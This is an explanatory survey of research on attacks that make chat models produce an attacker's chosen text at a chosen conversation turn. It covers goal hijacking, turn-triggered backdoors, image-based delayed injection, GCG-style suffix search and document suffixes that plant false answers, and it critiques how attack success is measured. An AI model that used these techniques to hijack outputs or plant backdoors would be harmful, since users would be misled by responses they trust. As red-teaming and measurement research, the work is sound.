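# Multi-turn attacks that control what a language model says at a chosen turn

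## What does it mean to control what a model says at a chosen turn?

A chat model is a language model that people use through conversation. Each turn consists of one user message and the model's response. Much of the research on attacking chat models studies whether an attacker can get a forbidden response at all. A smaller body of work studies whether an attacker can decide in advance what the model will say at one particular point in the conversation, called the chosen turn. The attacker may specify this turn by number, such as the fourth response, or by a condition, such as the first time the user asks about shares. The target string is the exact text, or the key words, that the attacker wants to appear there. Often the attacker also wants the model to behave normally until then, because a user who has had several good answers has little reason to doubt the next one.

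### How a chat model answers

Every chat model works by continuing a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers who work with open models, stresses that training on conversations does not change this. Before each response, the software around the model must therefore turn the conversation into a single sequence. It adds the new message to the history (all messages and responses before the current turn) and writes everything out according to a fixed set of rules, the chat template. The template inserts tags and separators that mark where each part begins and whether it came from the user or the model. Hugging Face notes that the formats differ even between models built on the same base model.

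In modern templates the markers are special tokens that only the template can insert. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a user types the same characters, the software breaks them into several ordinary tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists the contents of the single stream: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the earlier dialogue, any retrieved content such as web pages, and the model's own reasoning. An attacker who gets text into any of these places changes the input for later responses as long as the text stays there.

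The stream contains no turn number, so only the pattern of tags and separators indicates that the next response will be the fourth and not the first. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He et al., 2026) points out that this pattern is enough for a model to learn from.

The model then generates its response one token at a time. Write $u_i$ for the user's message at turn $i$, $a_i$ for the model's response, and $H_k = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1})$ for the history before turn $k$. If the response at turn $k$ consists of the tokens $a_{k,1}, \dots, a_{k,L}$, its probability is

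$$p(a_k \mid H_k, u_k) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(a_{k,l} \mid H_k, u_k, a_{k,1}, \dots, a_{k,l-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the history, the new message and the response tokens before it. At the first turn, the history $H_1$ is empty. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) uses the same formula with an image as an additional input.

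Exact wording is hard to elicit because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the target string has twelve tokens and the model assigns each one a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it. A system that samples each token according to these probabilities will produce the whole string with a probability of about 0.28. If the system always takes the most probable token instead, the attacker needs the right token to rank first at all twelve steps, by however small a margin.

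### Three goals in one conversation

Suppose someone bakes bread with a model's help. In their first message, they ask how to revive a neglected sourdough starter, and in the second, how long dough should rise in a cold kitchen. In the third, they ask for a recipe in grams instead of cups, and in the fourth, which flour to buy. The developers have trained the model never to reveal a certain bakery's secret recipe, which stands in for the dangerous instructions that real studies use.

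One attacker wants the recipe and does not care when it comes. Any of the four responses will do, in any wording. This is the usual goal in research on multi-turn attacks. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of 45 such methods, write the condition for success as

$$\exists\, t \le N \quad \text{such that} \quad s_t \ge \tau,$$

where $N$ is the largest number of turns the attacker may use, $s_t$ is the score that a judge gives after turn $t$, and $\tau$ is the score that counts as success.

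A more demanding attacker wants the recipe in the fourth and last response. The condition becomes $s_N \ge \tau$, with $N$ fixed in advance. The first goal can easily be mistaken for this one because, in the simplest designs that Li and colleagues describe, the judge scores the most recent response and the attack stops as soon as the score is high enough. The successful response is then always the last one, but only because the attack stops there, whether at turn two or turn seven.

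The third attacker wants the model's fourth response to read "You should buy Tallow Hill flour" (an invented brand) and the first three to be ordinary baking advice. The attack succeeds only if the target string appears at turn four and not earlier. Researchers call an early appearance "leakage." Making a model give a predetermined output instead of answering the user's request is called "goal hijacking."

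A model that never reveals the recipe may still be open to the third attacker. The flour sentence breaks no safety rule, and an honest assistant could say the same thing on its merits, so training a model to refuse harmful requests won't obviously stop it from saying the sentence. Success at the first goal is also weak evidence of success at the third, because an attacker who can get the recipe out somewhere within four turns, in whatever words the model chooses, has controlled neither the turn nor the wording.

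### Why a later turn is harder than the first

At turn one, an attacker who writes the message controls the whole input apart from the developer's instructions. By turn four the input also contains three responses that the model generated itself, and the attacker usually wrote none of them. Let $y^*$ be the target string and suppose that the user's messages are fixed. The probability that the model produces $y^*$ at turn $k$ is then an average over everything it might have said on the way:

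$$P(y^* \text{ at turn } k) = \sum_{a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}} p(y^* \mid H_k, u_k) \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} p(a_i \mid H_i, u_i).$$

To also require normal behaviour, we exclude from the sum every history in which the target string has already appeared. An attack that works after one particular set of baking answers is of little use if the model would rarely give those answers. When Schlarmann and Hein tested images that carry a delayed message, they therefore had the model generate every intermediate response afresh instead of reusing the transcript on which they had built the attack.

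If the attacker does not write the user's messages either, the average must also be taken over those messages. At turn two, the model might ask how cold the kitchen is. The user's third message would then answer that question, the request for grams would move to turn four, and the question about flour would come at turn five or never. One reason to define the chosen turn by its topic rather than its number is that an attack triggered by the flour question still works if that question comes later.

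An attack that can succeed at any turn also has more chances than one that must succeed at a chosen turn. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of working at each turn, a made-up figure, and that the turns are independent, which is unrealistic. It would work at least once in four turns 76% of the time, but at turn four only 30% of the time. If the target string also had a 10% chance of leaking at each of the first three turns, the attack would produce it at turn four and not before only 22% of the time.

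The conversation history can also help the attacker. An attacker who writes the messages can adapt each one to the model's last response, and Li and colleagues describe a large family of methods that use early turns to change how the model interprets later ones. Whether a long conversation helps or hurts the attacker therefore depends a good deal on who the attacker is.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker in most of this research is the user. Li and colleagues assume the attacker can send messages, observe the responses and plan the next message accordingly, but cannot tamper with the model, its safety training data or the systems that run it. The attacker usually has black-box access, which means they can see only the model's responses. White-box access, which means access to the model's weights and gradients, allows more powerful methods, but users of a commercial service do not normally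 have it.

A third-party attacker never takes part in the conversation. The attacker prepares a document, email, web page or image and waits for an honest user, or a tool that fetches material for the model, to bring it in. Schlarmann and Hein's attacker, for example, posts a slightly altered picture online and cannot control what people ask after uploading it. The attacker has to finish preparing the material before the conversation begins and cannot adjust it if the conversation takes an unexpected direction.

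A supplier who tampers with training has even less control over the conversation but much more over the model. In the case Lu and colleagues study, the attacker alters the code that scores the model's outputs during fine-tuning but leaves the stored training data untouched, and does not control the messages or how the model is run afterwards. This creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. A trigger can be a word or a topic, but here it is the turn's position in the conversation.

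Official classifications are roughly similar. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's categories for generative AI include direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and supply-chain attacks, which correspond fairly well to attacks by the user, the third party and the supplier.

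The meaning of "jailbreak" is less settled. Broadly, it means any input, or series of inputs, that makes a model produce output its safety training should prevent. Some authors use it only for attacks by the user. Schlarmann and Hein, for example, contrast jailbreaking with the case they study, where the user is the victim. Ye and colleagues classify a user's message that imitates the developer's instructions, or fakes earlier responses from the model, as both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, because text from a less trusted source has taken on the authority of a more trusted one.

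### "Say What I Want"

Attempts to dictate a chatbot's reply predate today's chat models. In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether an algorithm could find a message that makes a chatbot reply with a sentence the attacker chose, or something close to it. They used a publicly available recurrent neural network trained on 2.5 million short Twitter exchanges and treated it as a black box.

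Their method was to train a second network, the Reverse Dialogue Generator, which works backwards from the target reply to a message that might produce it. They first sent 160,000 Twitter posts to the chatbot, collected its replies, and trained the generator to recover each post from the reply. Reinforcement learning came next. The generator proposed messages for a target $O^*$, the chatbot answered each with some output $O$, and the generator earned a reward equal to the similarity of the two,

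$$R = \cos(\bar{e}_O, \bar{e}_{O^*}),$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the normalised average of the vectors that represent the words of a sentence. Rewards below 0.5 counted as zero. In the tests the generator wrote up to 200 candidate messages for each target, and the researchers tried them all on the chatbot and kept the best. One round of training served for any number of targets, which matters to an attacker who cannot send unlimited messages to somebody else's system.

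Liu and colleagues used as targets 600 replies that the chatbot had given to other messages and 600 sentences by real people on Twitter. An attempt succeeded if the similarity between the chatbot's reply and the target passed a preset threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the generator succeeded for roughly 80% to 100% of targets. At 0.7, it succeeded for about 80% or more of the chatbot's own replies of at least four words. It did clearly worse on the human sentences, which Liu and colleagues attributed to such chatbots' tendency to give bland replies to almost anything.

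The figures at the 0.5 threshold overstate how much control the method gives. For the human sentences, the researchers also sent the chatbot the original posts that people had been replying to. The replies' similarity to the target averaged 0.44 for targets of one to three words, 0.52 for four to six words and 0.57 for seven to ten, so an ordinary message already passed the threshold on average for all but the shortest targets. The best of 200 crafted messages raised these averages to 0.62, 0.69 and 0.73, which is a real gain but far from reliably producing the exact target. The measure can also give a high score to a reply that partly contradicts the target. When the target was "i'm just trying to be a good person", the chatbot's reply began by denying it ("i'm not") and went on about trying to be a better person, yet the pair scored 0.952. Some of the published examples do match the target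 word for word.

In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) had already run a stricter test on similar chatbots. They had white-box access and searched for messages that would produce a target exactly, changing one word at a time with the gradients as a guide. For a technical-support chatbot, they found such messages for 65% or 83% of the ordinary replies on their list, depending on the design of the network. They found none for hostile sentences, except in chatbots trained on film subtitles, where the rate was 3% to 7%. They found none for random strings of common words in any chatbot, even under looser definitions of success. These results suggest that the chatbots could not be made to say just anything, but they do not prove that no such messages exist, because the search also missed between a sixth and a third of the replies that the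 support chatbot was known to give.

The Michigan State group followed *Say What I Want* with *Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020), which aimed only to make a single chosen word appear somewhere in the reply. They trained a new generator for each word and succeeded for 65% of 200 common words and 30% of 50 offensive ones, even though the search for the offensive words used twice as many samples per round and twice as many rounds.

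In all three studies, the chatbot received one message with no conversation history. The chosen turn was always the first, so there were no earlier responses to get past or keep normal.

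## How is success measured against a target string?

The three early studies each used a different rule for success. One required the exact target, one accepted a reply that was similar enough, and one looked for a single chosen word. The same replies would have given a different success rate under either of the other rules. In a longer conversation, researchers also have to decide which turns count.

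### Does the response match the target?

Exact match is the strictest rule. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) applies it to a list of hostile sentences. An attack succeeds if the model produces the target sentence under greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token. A program can check this, and nobody can dispute the result. But the rule counts "I'd buy Tallow Hill flour" as a miss when the target is "You should buy Tallow Hill flour", although the user gets the same advice. It also needs a single correct text. Lu and colleagues used exact match when their backdoor produced one fixed sentence. When they trained the backdoor to shorten each answer instead, the right output differed between conversations, and they switched to quality scores from GPT-4.

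Some metrics called "exact match" are less strict than the name suggests. The one in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) is a graded score. Let $\ell$ be the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If the target has $n$ words and the output has $m$, the score is

$$r = \min\left(\frac{\ell}{n}, \frac{\ell}{m}\right).$$

A score of 1 means that the two texts are identical. But "You should not buy Tallow Hill flour" contains all six words of the target and adds only "not", so it scores 6/7, or about 0.86, while giving the opposite advice. Any threshold at or below 6/7 would count it as a success.

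*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) studies models that can call tools, so the target is a particular call with particular arguments. The right tool name earns 0.4 points, the arguments earn up to 0.6, and only a total above 0.99 counts as success. Numbers must therefore match very closely, but text is scored by which characters the two strings contain, regardless of their order. A delivery note for "12 bags to 21 Mill Lane" would get full marks against a target of "21 bags to 12 Mill Lane".

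Keyword rules allow for differences in wording. The researcher lists words that the response must contain and words that it must not, such as the names of rival brands. These rules can wrongly pass or fail a response. "I'd avoid Tallow Hill" passes because it contains the required name, unless the researcher also forbade "avoid", while a response that recommends Tallow Hill over a named rival fails because it mentions the rival. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes false positives from simple substring matching, which occur when short, common words that an attack plants, such as "positive", appear by chance in an innocent explanation. The paper's remedy was to match only whole words. For one-word answers, this worked better than asking another language model to judge, because the judges often mistook a legitimate "yes" or "no" for the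 result of an attack.

Another shortcut is to check only the opening words. Many jailbreaks aim to make the model begin with a phrase of agreement, in the hope that it will then continue to comply, and it is easy to test for that phrase or for the absence of a stock refusal. However, the rest of the response may be useless to the attacker. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), the researchers optimised a suffix to make two Qwen2.5 models comply with harmful requests. The models gave compliant answers, but on unrelated topics such as Marvel characters and fitness tips, and the average harmfulness scores on the requests used for the optimisation were 0.049 and 0.026 out of 1. In *ICON*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term "soft" failure for a response that opens with agreement and then withholds the details.

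With white-box access, researchers can calculate the probability of the target string without waiting for the model to produce it. This probability shows how close a failed attempt came, so it is useful for improving an attack. Schlarmann and Hein maximise its logarithm when they alter an image. The probability of the whole string can be much lower than that of each token. If a target string has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.95, given the tokens before it, the whole string appears in about 36% of sampled responses, because $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. To reach 90%, each token would need a probability of about 0.995.

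A string can have a high average token probability and still be unlikely. If 19 tokens are certain and the last has a probability of 0.01, the average is 0.95, but sampling produces the whole string only 1% of the time. Greedy decoding would almost certainly never produce it, though it would always produce a string whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95. The likelihood also covers only one wording of the target and one conversation history.

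Similarity scores are higher when a response is closer to the target in vocabulary or meaning. But a denial can resemble the sentence it denies, as one of the Twitter chatbot's replies did. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (Nihal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence-similarity model to estimate whether a conversation is moving towards the attacker's objective, but a separate judge to decide whether the attack succeeded. That seems sensible, since an estimate used to steer the conversation can be wrong fairly often and still help.

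The judge is usually another language model, and it usually scores harmfulness. A rubric in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) runs from 1, for a refusal or a change of subject, to 5, for detailed harmful content with no hedging. It applies only to the text after a forced opening, so the opening words alone don't raise the score. Lin and colleagues use StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both whether the model refused and how good the harmful content was. These scores suit an attacker who wants the bakery's secret recipe, but not one who wants the flour sentence. Because the flour sentence is harmless, it would score near the bottom even if it appeared word for word at the right turn, and a dangerous answer that the attacker never specified would get full marks.

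A judge model can instead look for a particular answer. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) studies systems that look up documents before they answer. The attacker plants a document that supports a false answer. The judge receives the question, the true answer, the attacker's answer and the response, and decides whether the response endorses the attacker's answer. A manual review of 150 randomly sampled judgments found 98.0% of them correct. This is better evidence than agreement between two judge models, which may share the same mistakes. Nihal and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o agreed on 97.36% of 720 outputs, which supports using the cheaper judge but doesn't show how often both were wrong.

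### Which turns count?

With $s_t$, $\tau$ and $N$ as before (score, threshold and last turn), the most generous rule takes the best score over all turns:

$$S_{\text{any}} = \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{1 \le t \le N} s_t \ge \tau\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Nihal and colleagues define success in this way. Lin and colleagues look only at the final turn:

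$$S_{\text{final}} = \mathbf{1}\left[s_N \ge \tau\right].$$

For a target string at a chosen turn $k$, let $m_t$ equal 1 if the response at turn $t$ matches the target under whichever match rule the researchers use, and 0 if it does not. Success then requires a match at turn $k$ and none before it:

$$S_{\text{chosen}} = m_k \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} (1 - m_i).$$

A single early match makes the product zero. The table applies all three rules to a four-turn conversation in which turn four is the chosen turn. For the first two rules, it uses a match in place of a high score.

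| Where the target appears | Any turn | Final turn | Turn four and not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn two only | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Turn four only | Success | Success | Success |
| Turns two and four | Success | Success | Failure |

When the chosen turn is the last one and the match rule stays the same, the success rate cannot rise from left to right. The size of any drop depends on how often the target appears early, so readers can't calculate the right-hand rate from a paper that reports only the left-hand one.

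Some definitions fall between these rules. *Siren* (2025) requires that the judge find the final response harmful and that the output of the whole conversation match the attacker's goal, so earlier responses can supply part of the content. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, allows for a judge that reads either the latest response or the whole history. A judge that reads the whole history may give credit for a recipe that the model provided in pieces. That is reasonable if the attacker wants the recipe, but it does not show control over any one turn.

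The formula for the chosen turn also ignores everything after turn $k$, so repeating the flour sentence at turn five doesn't affect the score. An advertiser might be happy with the repetition, but someone who wants the advice to look spontaneous would need to count it as a failure too.

### Target success and context success

Schlarmann and Hein come close to the third rule, with a topic as the trigger in place of a turn number. Their altered image should leave the conversation normal until the user asks, for example, which stock to buy. They set $s_{\text{target}}$ to 1 if the response to that question passes a keyword test, and $s_{\text{context}}$ to 1 if none of the earlier responses contains a keyword related to the target. An attack counts only if both hold:

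$$s_\wedge = s_{\text{target}} \wedge s_{\text{context}}.$$

The average of $s_\wedge$ over the attacked images is the combined success rate.

Reporting how often the target appears at the chosen turn and how often it leaks earlier doesn't show how often an attack achieves the first without the second. Suppose that in 100 conversations the target appears at the right turn in 80 and leaks early in 25. If all 25 leaks occur among those 80 conversations, the combined success rate is 55%. If 20 of the leaks occur in the conversations that missed the target, only five of the 80 hits also leaked, and the combined rate is 75%. A report of target success alone would give 80% in both cases.

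The keyword test is stricter about some errors than others. In the stock scenario, the response must contain "GameStop" and must not contain the names of certain other companies, the term "ETF" or a phrase such as "not buy GameStop". A response that recommends GameStop but mentions Nvidia as a safer alternative therefore fails. In the phone scenario, the response must contain the full name "Motorola Moto G56", but "Motorola", "Moto" or "G56" alone counts as leakage if it appears earlier. The rules in both scenarios make success harder, so the test probably underestimates it. However, the test can also count a wrong response as a success. "I'd stay away from GameStop" would pass because the list of forbidden phrases does not cover that wording. The test never requires the full target sentence, "You should buy GameStop (GME) stock immediately", so a high score shows control over the recommendation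 but not over the exact text.

To check the metric, Schlarmann and Hein showed four participants 28 target turns and 28 context turns and asked whether each response exhibited the target behaviour. The participants' answers agreed with the metric every time. Participants also described 95.2% of the context turns as helpful, which matters because a nonsensical response would pass the leakage test if it contained no keyword.

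All of these turns came from conversations that the metric had already scored as successes, so the study tests whether counted successes are real. The result is good, with no errors in 28 target turns, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The study does not test whether the metric missed any successes, such as the response that named GameStop and Nvidia together. The 95.2% also leaves out the context turns of failed attacks, where the image may have damaged the model's answers more. A random sample from all conversations, like the one in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, would have covered both.

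### Counting turns instead of conversations

For backdoors that depend on the turn number, Lu and colleagues use two separate rates. In their main experiment the model should behave normally for eight turns and give a fixed response from the ninth turn onward. Let $N_t$ be the number of target turns in the test and $N_a$ the number of those at which the fixed response appears. Among the other turns, let $N_c$ be the number without the fixed response and $N_f$ the number at which it appears by mistake. The attack success rate and the clean rate are

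$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_a}{N_t}, \qquad \text{CR} = \frac{N_c}{N_c + N_f}.$$

Both rates are per turn, while the combined success rate for images is per conversation, and the difference can be large. If each turn has a 99% chance of being clean and the turns are independent, all eight opening turns are clean in about 92% of conversations ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$). Lu and colleagues report an average clean rate of 98.95% on dialogue datasets the backdoor had not been trained on, which gives almost the same figure.

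Turns in a conversation are unlikely to be independent, since a model that has leaked the target once can read it in the history afterwards. Assuming independence tends to underestimate how many conversations stay clean through all their opening turns. For example, in 100 conversations with eight opening turns each, a 99% clean rate means eight leaks among 800 turns. Those leaks leave 92 conversations with clean openings if each falls in a different conversation, but 99 if all eight fall in the same one. The clean rate per turn is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a count per conversation.

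Lu and colleagues point out that the clean rate has another gap because it records only whether the attacker's response appeared. A model that answered every early question badly in its own words would have a clean rate of 100%. They therefore also asked GPT-4 to rate the early responses of the backdoored and clean models.

Pooling the target turns also hides the success rate at each turn. Every turn from the ninth onward is a target turn, so the attack success rate averages over the ninth response and all later ones. An attacker who needs to control the ninth response would want the rate for that turn alone.

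### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Two papers may both report an "attack success rate" but mean different things by it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing such rates makes sense only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and are accurate enough to stand in for those quantities. They found that published jailbreak comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

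One of their cases is a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a model from 2023, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the original researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For the second, the judge saw a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one in 392 is

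$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

So a weak attack with many tries can beat a strong one with a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without an attack. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the responses highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with a similar but not identical judge.

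Repetition helps with target strings in the same way. The 20-token string that appears in 36% of responses would appear at least once in five independent attempts about 89% of the time. Whether that figure is fair depends on the attacker. A user who wants a certain response can restart the conversation as often as the service allows. An attacker who posts an altered image can test many beforehand and keep the best, but gets only one attempt in each conversation where an honest user uploads it.

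Trying more strategies raises the measured success rate, just as drawing more samples does. Nihal and colleagues tried five conversation patterns on each request. Against Claude 3 Haiku, the success rate was 75.0% when a request counted as a success if any of the five patterns worked, and 36.7% for the best single pattern. They list 67.9% for a rival attack, X-Teaming, so which attack ranks higher depends on which of the two rates is used.

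Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn jailbreaks within one framework to measure how much the judge and the budget affect success rates. Under each attack's own judge, an attack called Foot-In-The-Door succeeded on 86.8% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and one called Crescendo on 74.2%. When three judges all had to agree, the same outputs gave 17.6% for Foot-In-The-Door and 64.8% for Crescendo, reversing their order. Requiring unanimity can never raise a rate, but that doesn't explain why Foot-In-The-Door lost 69 points and Crescendo nine. In a separate test, the success rate of an attack called X-Teaming against GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 31.8% when they cut the budget from 50 interactions to 10 and also restricted retries and restarts.

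Using the same judge for everything doesn't fully solve the problem. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. The reported success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes for one model and undercounts them for the other. Leakage checks have a similar problem, since they can make an error at every turn. A check that wrongly flags 2% of clean responses would mark about 15% of clean eight-turn openings as leaked, if its errors are independent.

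A report on control at a chosen turn that other researchers could compare with their own would therefore state:

- The chosen turn, by number or by condition, and whether the target may appear again afterwards.
- The target string, and how often the model produces it when nobody is attacking. A recommendation for a popular phone may need no attack at all.
- The match rule, with its keyword lists, thresholds or judge instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.
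- Leakage before the chosen turn, counted per conversation, and the combined rate as well as its two parts.
- The sampling settings, including whether decoding was greedy, and how many cases lie behind each rate. Schlarmann and Hein use sets of 20 images, so one image moves a rate by five points, and a result of 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%.
- The number of attempts for each target, and whether the attacker could have made and selected among them in practice.
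- Whether the model generated the intermediate responses afresh during the test or the researchers reused a saved transcript.

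## How much of a single response can an attacker dictate?

The early chatbot studies searched for messages that would produce a given reply, but a failed search did not show whether such a message existed. Two papers from 2023 address this question with ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can bring a system to a desired state. Other work measures how much text an attacker can dictate and how much input that takes.

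### Which outputs can an attacker reach?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, divide the model's input into two parts. The attacker has to accept the imposed text $x_0$ but may choose the control input $u$. An output is reachable if at least one control input makes the model produce it, and the reachable set contains all such outputs:

$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{the model produces } y \text{ from } u + x_0 \text{ for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \,\}.$$

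Here $|u|$ is the length of the control input in tokens and $k$ is the maximum length. The model uses greedy decoding, so every input has exactly one output. The definition leaves out the trivial case in which the attacker writes the output into the response directly. A model is "$k$-$\epsilon$ controllable" on a set of texts and target outputs if at most a share $\epsilon$ of the targets lies outside the reachable set:

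$$\Pr\{\, y \notin R^k(x_0) \,\} \le \epsilon.$$

In the experiments, each target was a single token. Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They searched for a control input that, placed before each passage, would make the model output the token that actually comes next in the article. They started with inputs of one token and stopped at ten. The search succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b).

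The real next token is an easy target because models are trained to predict it. When the target was one of the 75 tokens that the model ranked most likely after a passage, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Even so, four or fewer control tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets that the search reached, unlikely tokens needed about as many control tokens as likely ones.

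These rates are lower bounds, since a better search might have found more. Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit from the other side, though only for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. They split the layer's output into a contribution from the control input and one from the imposed text. The desired output is unreachable if, for any imposed token $i$,

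$$\lVert Y^{\max,i}_{x,\perp} \rVert > k\,\gamma_i.$$

The left side measures how far the imposed text, on its own, pulls the layer's output away from the desired direction. The right side is the most that $k$ control tokens can do to cancel that pull. It grows in proportion to $k$, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs when the control input is longer. The factor $\gamma_i$ has a sum over all imposed tokens in its denominator, so a longer conversation history lowers the limit, other things being equal. But a real model stacks many such layers with other components in between, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether an attacker could make it say "You should buy Tallow Hill flour".

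Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of several tokens to future work, but counting gives a rough limit. A model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has about $V^{10}$ control inputs of up to ten tokens, and each produces one output. There are $V^{11}$ possible outputs of eleven tokens, so for a given imposed text, at most about one in $V$ of them is reachable, or about one in 65,536 for Falcon. Nearly all of the possible outputs are gibberish, however, so the few that an attacker would want may still be reachable.

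Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, consider only meaningful sentences, which they define as anything that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it with probability close to 1 in a finite number of steps. In a conversation, they call the last $\ell$ tokens controllable if, for any starting context and any desired ending of that length, some finite sequence of user inputs leads to that ending. This is close to control at a chosen turn, but the attacker may take as many turns as they need, and the earlier responses don't have to look normal.

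Soatto and colleagues conclude that chatbots are controllable, but I would rely on their definition more than on that conclusion.

The proof by Soatto and colleagues requires a position in the context where, with everything else fixed, each choice of token leads to a different next token and every possible next token can be produced. If that held for the tokens that Bhargava and colleagues controlled, a single one would have been enough for any target, but ten often were not. The proof also assumes that a suitable prompt exists for practically every meaning, which Soatto and colleagues call the most fragile element of their analysis. In their equations, the user and the chatbot each contribute only one token per step. They also make no prediction for gibberish inputs, which the most effective search methods tend to produce.

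### How does an attacker find the input?

Even if some input produces the flour sentence, the attacker still has to find it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible inputs of 20 tokens.

The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker sets aside a few positions in the input, usually called the suffix, and fills them with arbitrary tokens. The loss measures how far the model is from producing the target string $t_1, \dots, t_m$:

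$$\mathcal{L}(S) = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(t_j \mid x, S, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}),$$

where $S$ is the suffix and $x$ is the rest of the input. The loss approaches zero as the target string becomes certain.

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token can't change by a small amount. GCG therefore calculates the gradient of the loss at each suffix position as if tokens were continuous, and uses it to estimate which replacements would lower the loss. A 20-token suffix allows about a million single replacements, and the gradient narrows these to a few thousand. Since the estimate is often wrong, GCG runs the model on a random sample of these candidates, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats.

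Calculating the gradient requires white-box access, because it means working backwards through the network's weights. Comparing candidates requires only the probabilities of the target tokens, and some commercial services reveal a few of these. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, describe a random search that changes suffix tokens and keeps the changes that help. They note that OpenAI's interface provides log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens. That may be enough to push a response towards opening with "Sure", but the attacker gets no signal about a target token ranked below the top 20.

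*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) speeds up attacks by estimating the gradient from the model's internal states instead of calculating it, though the attacker still needs access to those states. Its baseline attacks used exact gradients to alter the vectors that represent the input tokens, which gives the attacker more freedom than choosing tokens. After ten steps, these baseline attacks succeeded on 36% of harmful requests for Qwen3-4B (2025), compared with 72% for Qwen2.5-3B (2024) and 49% for Llama-2-7B (2023). Success meant a jailbreak, so the figures don't show how often the attacker could have obtained a chosen sentence.

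### Why is an opening phrase not enough?

The GCG loss covers only the target string. If the target is "Sure", the search has no reason to care what follows. Wang and colleagues call the result "target string overfitting": the response begins as planned and then turns into a refusal or something irrelevant, much like the compliant answers about Marvel characters from the two Qwen2.5 models. They divide the probability of success according to whether the response opens with agreement ($A$) or refusal ($B$):

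$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(A)\Pr(\text{success} \mid A) + \Pr(B)\Pr(\text{success} \mid B).$$

Optimising the suffix raises $\Pr(A)$, the probability that the model agrees, but may not raise $\Pr(\text{success} \mid A)$. If a suffix makes the model agree 95% of the time, and a useful answer follows in 30% of those cases, the model agrees and then helps only about 29% of the time. Successes without agreement add little to this, because a response that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to help.

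An attacker who wants the flour sentence can put the whole sentence in the target string. The model might still add that it cannot recommend a brand. To counter this, the attacker can also include the special token that ends the model's turn, so that the search also favours stopping there.

In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this with documents that contain a false statement, such as that the BBC developed macOS. They added a 20-token suffix to each document and optimised it to make the model output the planted answer, followed by a full stop and the end-of-turn token. They used versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept only questions on which the model had rejected the document, so the success rate without a suffix was zero.

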